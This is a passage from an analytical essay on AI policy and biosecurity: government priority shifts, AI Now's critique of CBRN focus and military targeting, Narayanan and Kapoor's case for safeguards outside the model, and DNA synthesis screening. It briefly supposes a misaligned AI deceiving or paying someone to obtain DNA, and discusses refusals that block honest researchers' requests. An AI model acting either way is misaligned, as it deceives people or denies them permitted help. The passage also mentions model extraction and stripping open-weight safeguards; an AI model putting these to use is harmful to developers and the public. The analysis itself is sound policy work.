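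This case is some of the best evidence for the distraction claim, because ministers announced the new priorities and the abandoned one together. The Labour government was also less openly hostile to fairness than the new administration in Washington, so it is harder to argue that it would have dropped that priority anyway.

However, the institute had already combined biological testing with work on AI's effects on society for fifteen months, so it did not have to give up one to do the other. The timing suggests a political explanation. Three days before the announcement, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance attacked heavy regulation. The British government was also courting AI companies in the hope of economic growth. If it wanted to sound tough on security while dropping bias,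 it could have cited cyberattacks and fraud without mentioning biology. The bioweapons warning probably made the decision easier to defend, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause.

### The American government turns against fairness

The American case is much clearer. The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes voluntary technical standards. NIST had studied bias in facial recognition, and in 2023 it published a widely used framework for managing AI risks that lists fairness as one characteristic of a trustworthy system.

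In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed mentions of AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from its instructions to researchers and companies working with the AI Safety Institute, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included evaluating AI systems for national security risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

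In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. The plan's biosecurity section called for mandatory screening by companies that supply synthetic DNA to federally funded institutions, and for the renamed centre to evaluate advanced models for biological risks.

The Trump administration would have removed fairness from AI policy even if nobody had ever connected chatbots with bioweapons, though someone who read only the plan might conclude that it had traded fairness for biosecurity. On his first day in office, President Trump had ordered federal agencies, including those that had nothing to do with AI, to end their diversity programmes. In April he told them to stop enforcing, as far as possible, rules against practices that unintentionally disadvantage one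 group.

Biosecurity did not gain from the first round of cuts either, since the reporting rule for large biological models ended with Biden's order in January 2025. Six months later, biological risk returned to federal AI policy but fairness did not. Concern about biosecurity therefore outlasted the change in policy but did not cause it.

AI ethics researchers might still object when a government accepts only "national security" as a reason to test AI. Researchers then have an incentive to describe their work in those terms, which don't cover housing discrimination. Biosecurity specialists who work with such a government benefit from the rule, though they did not create it.

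### Europe makes weapons compulsory and discrimination a matter of judgement

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 with separate rules for particular uses and for general-purpose models. Companies that use AI for purposes such as hiring or lending would have duties meant to prevent discrimination. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act's introductory text includes both easier development of weapons and harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of these risks.

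A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the second set of duties. Independent experts wrote it with comments from about a thousand participants. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist among the most prominent members of the misalignment camp, helped lead the work on catastrophic risks.

The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In the third draft, from March 2025, discrimination appeared instead on a list of additional risks that companies could choose to consider. Civil society groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act. They feared that companies would not assess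 risks to people's rights unless the code required it.

The final code requires every signatory with a model in the top category to assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which could include discrimination. But unlike the four named risks, discrimination counts only if the company itself decides that discrimination by its model is serious enough.

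Hostility to fairness explains less in the European Union than in the United States, because the EU kept its laws against discrimination and had just passed a new one. It is therefore more plausible that concern about weapons displaced concern about discrimination. The experts kept weapons and dropped discrimination when they had to choose risks for one short list, at a time when AI companies were pressing for a lighter code.

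They had a legal reason, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination fits that definition poorly, since a simple program can reject job applicants unfairly, while giving expert help with a weapon fits it well. The Act's separate rules on hiring and lending were meant to deal with much of the discrimination that people actually suffer. The critics answer that a general-purpose model can spread the same bias through thousands of products, whose makers cannot easily inspect or correct it. If they are right, the code left a gap that rules for individual uses will not close. Removing CBRN from the list would not close it either, because the Act did not limit the list to four risks.

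## Why does the AI Now Institute call the weapons focus misdirected?

Researchers at the AI Now Institute say governments have concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons that AI might one day help someone build, and have neglected the AI that armed forces already use to watch people and choose targets. Their argument is unusual because it contrasts one kind of weapon with another. Most people who say that fear of catastrophe distracts from present harms are thinking of biased decisions or lost jobs.

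*Mind the Gap*, by Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), is the fullest statement of this view. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, was a safety engineer in nuclear defence and aviation before she worked at OpenAI. Sarah Myers West helps lead the institute, and Meredith Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind a private messaging app.

*Mind the Gap* argues that officials concerned about hypothetical CBRN weapons came to favour a compute threshold and a limit on releasing models' weights, and that neither measure tracks what a model can do or covers military use. Meanwhile, companies train commercial models on personal data that armies and hostile governments could use for surveillance and targeting. The AI Now Institute's summary of the paper concludes that CBRN concerns "are not most pressing". This judgement about priorities rests on several claims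 that people can check.

### Was policy fixed on CBRN weapons?

The main evidence is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set a reporting threshold of 10²³ computing operations for biological models and 10²⁶ for all others. The lower threshold plainly came from a worry about biology, but the higher one had broader origins, because the order's definition of a potentially dangerous model also covered help with cyberattacks and the ability to evade human control.

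The government was also addressing personal data. In February 2024 Biden signed another order, which restricted sales of Americans' sensitive data to hostile countries and mentioned that those countries could use AI to exploit it. Khlaaf and colleagues complain that the order does not extend to AI models trained on such data. The Pentagon also had ethical principles for AI, but West said in Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* that voluntary principles were not enough when officials kept making exceptions to speed up adoption.

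Khlaaf and colleagues' word, "fixation", is therefore too strong. It is easier to defend the narrower complaint that rules for the most advanced commercial models barely addressed how armies used them.

### Compute thresholds and model weights

A compute threshold uses the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough guide to the model's abilities. Regulators find it convenient because a developer can estimate that amount in advance, while nobody knows what a model can do until it is tested.

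Khlaaf and colleagues object that computation is an unreliable guide, as the FAccT review also did. They point out that developers have matched large models using much less computation, and that almost no model in 2024 exceeded the general threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth of that in three years, and its developer would not have to report it.

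A regulator could deal with this by lowering the threshold from time to time, and Biden's order required the Commerce Department to keep its criteria up to date. That few models exceeded the threshold in 2024 is also weak evidence against it, since a rule meant for the next generation of models should cover few of the current ones. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the biological threshold twice but never examine it separately, and their evidence about cheaper copies concerns general-purpose models.

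The AI Now Institute has a stronger argument when it says that the thresholds left out military use. An army could adapt a model far below 10²⁶ operations to help select targets without anyone having to tell the government. Small models built for a single military task may even do it better than large general ones. This is a good reason to write a rule about military use, but not much of a reason to drop a reporting rule about how developers train their models. That rule lapsed with Biden's order, but the European Union's AI Act still uses a threshold, set at 10²⁵ operations, so the dispute about compute continues.

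Khlaaf and colleagues call the debate about publishing model weights futile because attackers can learn so much from a model they can only query. An attacker may be able to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, recover pieces of that data, or train a copy of the model on its answers.

These attacks are real, but they are poor substitutes for having the weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which Khlaaf and colleagues cite, recovered only a single layer. Training a copy on a model's answers takes money, skill and a great many queries. A large company might manage it, and Anthropic has accused Chinese AI firms of trying to reproduce Claude's abilities, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). An amateur who wanted help with a biological weapon would find it far easier to download an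 open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Keeping weights private therefore protects better against amateurs, who are the misuse camp's main worry about chatbots, than against the hostile governments that concern Khlaaf and colleagues.

Their position on weights is also somewhat at odds with their own fears, because a hostile army could adapt an open-weight model for targeting and no company could cut off its access. At the end of 2024, a news report quoted in AI Now Institute's *Meta says it's making its Llama models available* (2024) used the paper's warnings in covering Meta's offer of its models for American national security work, though armies elsewhere could already download the same models.

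The US government had not restricted the release of model weights. Biden's order called for developers of the largest models to report who held the weights and how they protected them, and in July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against immediate limits on publishing them.

### From personal data to targets

Militaries use intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR) to find out what is happening in a conflict and decide what to attack. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that ordinary chatbots could aid this work because of the data they are trained on. Companies train their models on material from the web and sometimes on records from data brokers, including information about identifiable people. The models retain traces of this information, which attackers can extract and no known method reliably removes. A hostile government could therefore use a commercial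 model to draw conclusions about another country's citizens.

The main examples Khlaaf and colleagues give are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza. All three relied on personal data, and Khlaaf and colleagues say they contributed to a large number of civilian deaths. Defense One cites a finding by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that Lavender was wrong nearly 10% of the time. The Defense One article also describes the three systems as foundation models, the general-purpose kind behind chatbots. Khlaaf and colleagues say the systems were not foundation models, but present them as a precedent for how armies might use such models.

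The Israeli systems show how much harm careless targeting can do, but not that personal data inside commercial models contributes to it. Whittaker told Defense One that Ukraine could not build anything like Lavender because it lacks detailed surveillance data on Russia's population. If the small amounts of personal information in commercial models were enough to build such a system, Ukraine would not need that surveillance data.

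Another of the paper's examples has a similar weakness. Someone connected smart glasses to a face-recognition service that found web pages about strangers, and a language model read the pages to work out each person's name and job. The personal information came from the web, so cleaning up the model's training data would not have protected anyone. In 2024 this part of the argument was about as hypothetical as the CBRN scenarios that Khlaaf and colleagues criticised.

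Events have since supported their broader warning that armies would use commercial models in war. In AI Now Institute's *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise* (2025), Khlaaf called an Associated Press investigation of Israel's use of American models the first confirmation that commercial models were being used directly in warfare. She later described one case from the investigation to Democracy Now!, in *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. A model translating intercepted Arabic had confused a payment with a payload, which put people on a target list, although someone caught the mistake.

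By March 2026 American forces were choosing targets in Iran with Project Maven, which uses technology from the defence contractor Palantir and incorporates Anthropic's Claude, according to Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the "Kill Chain"*. A company with some of the most detailed safeguards against biological misuse had therefore supplied a model for a targeting system, the kind of gap Khlaaf and colleagues had described. But Anthropic had also tried to stop the government from using its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company sued. Its concern about bioweapons evidently did not stop it from limiting military use, though its limits still allowed AI-assisted targeting.

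### Keeping military and commercial AI apart

Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that governments may have to separate personal data and military systems from commercial models. They want limits on collecting and selling personal data to extend to models trained on it. They also worry that governments could buy data about their own citizens that would otherwise require a warrant. They would require military developers to trace all the data and human labour that went into a system, and they want governments to investigate whether armies could build models without relying on commercial ones.

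The best argument for separation is the security risk that anyone who plants malicious material on the web may influence every model trained on it, including one that an army later adapts. The US Navy's chief information officer had already advised against using commercial models in operations.

Separating military models from commercial foundation models would do less for civilians. Khlaaf and colleagues admit that a purely military model would still make mistakes, and that an adversary who could see its answers might still extract data from it. Lavender was not a commercial foundation model, so a separation rule would not have affected it.

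None of these proposals would make a biological attack harder, but the reasoning behind them might help. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the data an AI system learns from makes it distinctive, and they recommend tracking data to control every class of AI weapon. In biology, that could mean keeping the most dangerous data out of training, though they do not develop the idea.

### How much the paper has to do with biology

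*Mind the Gap* contains almost no evidence about biological risk. Its only reference specifically about biology is an article on RAND's planning exercise, and Khlaaf and colleagues do not discuss the exercise's results. They call the CBRN danger hypothetical without examining how likely it is.

Their criticism of the safeguards cannot fill that gap. If compute thresholds miss capable models and attackers can get around limits on weights, people who fear bioweapons are less well protected than they thought. They could accept the technical argument in full and respond by asking for stronger measures.

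The complaint about military AI does not depend on the biological risk being small. A government might face a serious danger of an AI-assisted pandemic and still be wrong to let an unreliable model help choose whom to bomb. Only the claim that CBRN weapons are less pressing requires comparing the two dangers, and Khlaaf and colleagues do not make that comparison when they call one present and the other hypothetical.

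Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models covers both kinds of danger. The company said it had stopped five attempts over eight months to use Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model*, the company had not established that any of the scientists meant harm, and some of the work may have been for vaccines or treatments. The report also described governments using Claude to gather information about journalists and dissidents. Capital FM adds that in six cases people had used Claude to develop software for conventional weapons, including targeting systems. The evidence of surveillance is more definite than that of bioweapons work, as Khlaaf and colleagues would expect. But all of it comes from the company's own account, and the counts of five and six cases don't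 show how many people either danger might kill.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In April 2025, Khlaaf and West shifted the argument from which weapons governments worry about to who sets the limits. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning using the vocabulary of safety engineering while dropping its standards. They do not discuss biological weapons, but their framework applies to such weapons better than one might expect.

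The AI Now Institute's argument starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped invent modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts should estimate risks and society, through its elected institutions, should decide which to accept. Later specialists developed two measures from his ideas. Individual risk is one person's chance of dying in a given year, while societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people at once.

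The difference matters a great deal for pandemics. If an AI-assisted pandemic that kills one person in a thousand had a 1% chance of happening each year, each person's annual risk of dying from it would be one in 100,000, only a tenth of the upper limit Starr suggested for nuclear power. Yet the pandemic would kill about eight million people, and few governments would knowingly accept a 1% chance of that every year. Khlaaf and West associate heavy reliance on societal risk with autocracies and military organisations. They also write that democracies use both measures, and on that basis a democracy could reasonably give bioweapons special attention.

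Khlaaf and West are more persuasive about who decides how much risk is acceptable. They object that companies promise to prevent a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what that means or how small the chance must be. Conventional engineering is much more exact. One common standard allows a protective system at the strictest level to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Anthropic's 2026 rewording of its CB-2 threshold is a later example of what they objected to, because the company set its own limit.

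Numerical standards of this kind suit accidents better than attacks. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick. It is harder to estimate how often people will get past a chatbot's filters, because they look for weaknesses and can reuse and share any method that works. Khlaaf and West recognise this difference and treat misuse as separate from the hazards that safety engineering traditionally covers. This leaves open how a democratic process should set a limit for deliberate misuse, which is the main question about AI and bioweapons.

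In a 2025 report on the power of AI companies, the AI Now Institute also argued that talk of existential risk makes flawed systems look all-powerful and encourages an arms race with China. That passage is about machines with at least human-level intelligence, not biological weapons.

### Claude Mythos and the kill chain

Khlaaf was among the more prominent sceptics when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in 2026 and restricted access to it. In press comments collected on the AI Now Institute's website, she noted that the company had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools or published its false-positive rate, meaning how often it reported flaws that were not there. She called the announcement "a marketing post" and complained that the restrictions kept independent experts from checking Anthropic's claims.

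Khlaaf's request for a comparison with existing tools is the same test of marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues proposed. But these criticisms were about cybersecurity, and they don't fully apply to biology. Confirming that a model gives real help with a biological weapon is slower and more dangerous than confirming a software flaw, which an outside expert can do by examining the software. A commercial motive for an alarming announcement also doesn't show that the alarm is false. By the summer, she was telling Democracy Now! that AI models could indeed carry out cyberattacks, and that the companies that had built and instructed them to do so were to blame.

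She gave that interview to discuss a joint project with Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional attack through six stages, from collecting sensor data to assessing the damage. Khlaaf said that armies link several AI systems together, each with its own faults, so one system's mistakes feed into the next. She said human checks may not help much because people under time pressure tend to approve what a computer recommends. The project is about targeting, and Khlaaf did not mention biological weapons in the interview.

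The case against AI targeting also lacks a comparison with human error. Khlaaf put the accuracy of such systems at 30% to 60%, whereas +972's figure for Lavender implies about 90%. The two figures may refer to different systems or tasks, and neither shows how often people make the same mistakes without AI. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a safety standard because AI fails in ways that people do not and that are hard to predict. That is a reasonable position on what to permit, but estimating how many deaths AI has added still requires the comparison.

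*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Such studies are hard because the records are poor. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that an American military spokesperson said the armed forces had "no way of knowing" whether they had used AI in particular airstrikes. After a strike on a girls' school in Iran killed more than 170 people, Khlaaf said it was still unclear whether AI had played a part. Armies could settle some of these questions by recording which systems contributed to each strike, much as Khlaaf and colleagues had wanted training data to be traceable.

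## Which biological safeguards have AI ethics researchers supported?

AI ethics researchers have most clearly supported controls on the physical materials needed to make a biological weapon, especially synthesis screening. But most of the published arguments for these controls come from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, but Kapoor is a borderline member of the field. The AI Now Institute, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League do not appear to have taken a position on screening.

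Safeguards can act on the AI model, its biological training data, the supply of physical materials, or public health. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) divides them more simply into technical safeguards, which AI developers build to stop people getting harmful help from a model, and societal safeguards, which lie outside the model, mostly in the physical world. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse have to be societal.

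### The case for defences outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people usually can't tell whether a model is safe by examining only the model. The same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on who receives it and what they do next, and the model often lacks information about either.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text of the email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. A chatbot that writes the text isn't given the attachment, so it could reliably avoid helping criminals only by refusing to write emails for anyone.

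Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology. Most questions a weapon maker would ask a chatbot would be about general biology, so the model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to rule out helping. A model that screens requests by users' apparent intentions will turn away some honest researchers and still help some attackers.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of solving this problem by giving the model more information about its users. Access to someone's private records might help a chatbot assess their intentions better, but it would break a basic rule of computer security, that a system should have access only to what it needs, and the chatbot might leak the records.

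Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put defences where attackers use a model's output, as email filters do. They still see some value in refusals, because refusals can put off casual attackers and some material, such as child sexual abuse images, is harmful in any context. They also want every company that hosts a model to monitor its use and report misuse. An account's history of hundreds of questions reveals more about intent than any single question does.

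However, their argument holds the model to a very high standard. No safeguard, including synthesis screening, can guarantee that an attacker gets no help. A model that refused only the most suspicious questions might still reduce the risk with little inconvenience to honest biologists. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the 2024 essay, argues more generally that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others do not, so a blanket statement against either kind is unhelpful.

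### How much the argument has to do with biology

Narayanan and Kapoor draw most of their examples from computer security, and their passages on biology are short. In the 2024 essay, they did not name a biological equivalent of the email filter. They wrote that information about making pathogens was readily available online. They also criticised OpenAI's early experiment for testing only how well people found information, because an attacker would also need a laboratory and equipment.

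*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) calls the risk of bioweapons "real" and predicts that terrorists will find some use for language models, as people in most fields do. But it does not classify bioterrorism as an AI risk, any more than as an internet risk. It says concerns about AI and biology are "best addressed at the procurement and screening stages". It argues that restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment would work against attackers with or without AI, and that AI could improve the software that screens for dangerous sequences.

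Their fullest list of biological measures is in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, and using AI to assess the risks of new compounds. They also want trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences.

Their argument is easier to make for phishing than for biological attacks. Companies see phishing every day and can improve their filters, and a filter that misses one email in a hundred is still very useful. Biological attacks are too rare for suppliers to learn from failures in the same way, and a single miss could start a pandemic.

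Existing defences may not work against attackers who use AI. Sandbrink warned in 2023 that screening could miss new designs. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, cite research in which AI tools redesigned proteins of concern in ways that made them harder for existing software to detect. Updating the software greatly reduced the problem, which gives suppliers a reason to keep improving it rather than give up on screening.

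The claim that the information was already online is much less convincing now that models outscore virologists on questions about why experiments fail. But the argument about context doesn't depend on that claim, because a question about a failed experiment looks much the same whether an honest researcher or an attacker asks it.

### Safeguards compared by where they act

| Where it acts | Examples | Support from AI ethics researchers | Doubts or opposition from AI ethics researchers |
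|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Refusals, release limits, compute thresholds | Narayanan and Kapoor see limited value in refusals | Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing and bans on open-weight models; Khlaaf and colleagues criticise compute thresholds |
| Biological data | Keeping dangerous data out of training | None found for biology in particular | None found |
| Physical supply | Synthesis screening, tracking of materials | Narayanan and Kapoor | None found |
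| Public health | Pandemic prevention | Narayanan and Kapoor | None found |

Opposition to restricting models predates these essays. In the brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor, Narayanan and seven colleagues (2023) warned that licensing, and liability for harm that other people cause with a model, would burden developers of open-weight models most. They thought governments would do better to address some risks at downstream "choke points". In a summary of the brief, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones*, they called the evidence on biosecurity overstated.

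By 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were arguing more broadly against nonproliferation, their term for any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge to build capable models is already widespread and that training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. They also argue that restrictions would leave the market to a few companies. If many products relied on the same model, a weakness in it could affect all of them.

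In their 2026 reply, they concede that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Margaret Mitchell, another AI ethics researcher, approved of independent testing of models when she spoke to the Senate in 2024. Researchers can support testing and still oppose limits on release, because a government can examine a model without having the power to block it.

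AI ethics researchers have said much less about controls on biological training data, apart from the AI Now Institute's undeveloped idea of tracking the data behind AI weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose a related measure, which tries to make a trained model "forget" knowledge that has both harmful and legitimate uses. They object that it centralises control over AI. Their objection might also apply to leaving such knowledge out of training, but they do not discuss that.

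Besides supporting controls on physical supply in his essays, Kapoor signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter to American legislators. Other AI ethics researchers have offered weaker support. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology co-wrote the 2024 paper on open models with Kapoor and others, but it only raised the possibility of stronger controls at later steps.

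Public health measures are the least controversial, since they also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor repeat the old complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, and would welcome more spending prompted by worries about AI. But public health measures are slow. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out that although the COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. It wants to make biotechnology harder to misuse while those defences improve.

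### Why screening could suit all three camps

Screening appeals to people worried about misuse because it can stop a dangerous order whatever help the customer had in designing it. It should also appeal to those worried about misalignment. An AI system acting against its developers' wishes would need physical material to harm anyone with a design, and a supplier that verified customers' identities would be an obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that many defences against misuse will also protect people from misaligned systems.

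Neither kind of attacker is certain to be caught. An AI system might deceive or pay someone with a legitimate account. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site, so recent American guidance covers sales of those machines as well as orders for DNA.

AI ethics researchers can support screening without accepting companies' claims about their models. Screening doesn't require restricting open-weight models or giving a few large developers more control over AI.

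Doubts about whether AI would help attackers weaken the case for screening but don't remove it. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports a British economic analysis which found that compulsory screening would bring about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. If, purely for illustration, half of the risk in that estimate came from AI, and AI then turned out to be useless to attackers, the benefit would fall to £1.75, still more than the cost. Any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is, and two of the paper's three authors work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours compulsory screening.

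### Whether to regulate models as well

Narayanan and Kapoor present screening as part of an alternative to restricting models, whereas many biosecurity specialists want both. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls screening critical but says it should not be the only guardrail. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) welcomes a promise by developers of biological models to test for dangerous capabilities before release, but opposes relying on voluntary promises alone. Harvard's Belfer Center has proposed that government-licensed auditors enforce biological safeguards in the most advanced models.

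Narayanan and Kapoor write in their reply to Thompson that they would consider a government's response "extraordinary", and therefore in need of special justification, if it acted before anyone had demonstrated harm, restricted people who were not directly responsible, and bypassed the normal process of making laws. An emergency order banning the release of a model could meet all three conditions.

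Compulsory DNA screening also partly meets the conditions of Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because it applies before an attack has happened and burdens DNA suppliers and their honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the burden is light and that a legislature can impose it in the ordinary way, but supporters of a modest testing requirement for AI models could say the same about their proposal. The test is a better argument against emergency bans than against all regulation of models, and Narayanan and Kapoor do support transparency and auditing requirements.

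This disagreement is more about timing than principles. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that restrictions could delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models soon catch up. Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, and the United States has no universal screening requirement. A few months' delay would add little protection if screening were already universal and reliable, but it could be worth having now if governments used it to close that gap.

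### Customer checks and records as surveillance

Screening covers people as well as sequences, and some of the checks resemble the surveillance that AI ethics researchers often criticise. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes forms that ask every new customer for a name, contact details, a shipping address and an institution. Suppliers are supposed to compare the name with government watchlists. People who order a potentially dangerous sequence must also explain what it is for, provide evidence of their research history and pass further checks, which may include a video call or an official identity document. The letter that Kapoor signed also calls for suppliers to keep records of orders.

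An ethics researcher could object that the records would reveal what individual scientists were working on. They could also object that the watchlists would be more likely to cast suspicion on honest customers from some countries, because Carter and colleagues acknowledge that different people can share a name and that names in non-Latin scripts are especially hard to match. AI ethics researchers have studied this kind of unequal error for years.

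No AI ethics researcher appears to have made this objection to synthesis screening. Recorded worries about confidentiality come mostly from industry. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that a customer's sequences can be valuable intellectual property and that suppliers generally promise not to share them. American officials revising the government's guidance also discussed the risks of keeping lists of approved and prohibited customers, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*.

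Suppliers can limit the intrusion on customers' privacy by reserving detailed checks for dangerous sequences, which most customers never order. A law could also limit how long suppliers keep records and let customers challenge a refusal. Moving the checks to the AI model would not avoid the privacy problem, because monitoring chatbot users, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour, also requires companies to examine what people are doing.

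### Laboratories in poorer countries

People who support screening have also raised the objection about unequal access. Carter and colleagues, two of whom work for a Geneva non-profit that helps suppliers to screen, found that some common signs that a customer is legitimate are unreliable outside rich universities. Suppliers told them that researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, even at well-established universities. Some respected laboratories have no formal process for approving experiments, so they cannot provide a required signature. Start-ups and community laboratories can have similar difficulties.

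Kato and colleagues at SynBio4ALL Africa in Kampala add that poorer countries may struggle to implement screening rules. They support a shared minimum standard but want it to come with training, technical help and shared software. Otherwise, they warn, the rules could make participation in biotechnology more unequal.

Leaving poorer countries out of screening would be unfair to them, because an outbreak might start or spread there. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. They recommend that suppliers adopt screening in stages rather than meet a full standard at once. This makes it easier for suppliers to start, but an attacker could look for one still at an early stage.

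This objection resembles the usual concerns of AI ethics research, but again no AI ethics researcher appears to have raised it against synthesis screening.

### Who should bear the cost

Mandatory screening requires DNA suppliers to guard against a danger that AI companies say their own products may increase. Fortune (2026) hinted at this when it reported that the chief executives who signed the letter were asking for safeguards against a threat that their technology "has helped create". Kato and colleagues make the related legal point that duties on suppliers do not settle what developers of AI design tools should be held responsible for when someone misuses a design.

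The direct cost to suppliers seems modest. Quartz reports that opponents of mandatory screening worry about the burden on smaller companies and think any list of dangerous sequences would be subjective. Hovde and colleagues answer that free screening software exists and that clear rules would reduce costs, since suppliers don't know how much screening is enough. Paying experts to review suspicious orders can still be expensive. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) also list regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to their own advantage, as a risk.

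No AI ethics researcher appears to have accused AI companies of using synthesis screening to shift responsibility to DNA suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor have come closest to this objection, but they were writing about AI in general. In 2024 they admitted that downstream defences impose a great cost on the rest of society, and said developers should morally bear some of it because they profit from AI's beneficial uses. In 2026 they said one advantage of such defences was that they would "not impose costs on AI companies".

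The two positions are compatible only if there is a way to charge developers without restricting what they release. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that governments consider taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. A similar tax could fund screening software and expert reviews, including for suppliers in poorer countries.

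## Has any agreement on biological safeguards included AI ethics researchers?

The closest thing to such an agreement is an open letter of 4 June 2026 calling on American legislators to require synthesis screening. Sayash Kapoor signed it, along with leading biosecurity specialists and the heads of several AI companies. The signatories include all three camps only if Kapoor counts as an AI ethics researcher and the company heads count as part of the misalignment camp. No AI ethics organisation appears to have endorsed the letter or the Senate bill that the letter's organisers hoped to help.

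### A test for agreement

Almost everyone who works on AI would agree that governments should reduce biological risk, but they may have different measures in mind. One person may want checks on DNA orders, and another a ban on open-weight models, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. An agreement therefore counts here only if it names a particular biological safeguard and at least one person from each of the three camps has publicly put their name to it. Attending a meeting or helping to write a report is not enough, since a person can do either without accepting the conclusions.

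Requiring only one person from each camp is a lenient test, since three people could meet it by writing a blog post together, and that would not be a consensus. A stricter test would require an organisation from each camp, because an organisation that endorses a measure may put staff and money behind it.

A person who signs a letter speaks only for themselves, even if it lists their employer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's president, Wormuth, signed the June letter in her own name, and the organisation separately endorsed the Senate bill in a statement, *NTI Endorses Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. Kapoor's signature does not commit Princeton or other AI ethics researchers.

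### The letter of June 2026

Two think tanks organised the letter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, describes the Foundation for American Innovation as conservative-leaning and the Institute for Progress as nonpartisan. Josh Wentzel, a senior fellow at the Foundation, told him that the letter was a chance to show lawmakers that AI companies and DNA suppliers were equally concerned. So the organisers were mainly trying to show that the two industries agreed, and involving the AI ethics field does not seem to have been a goal.

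The signatories want screening to be compulsory for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA or make the machines that produce them. Suppliers would record orders and sequence data so that investigators could trace threats that screening missed. The signatories add that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know it can be traced. They asked Congress to act in its current session and suggested that states consider their own rules, based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

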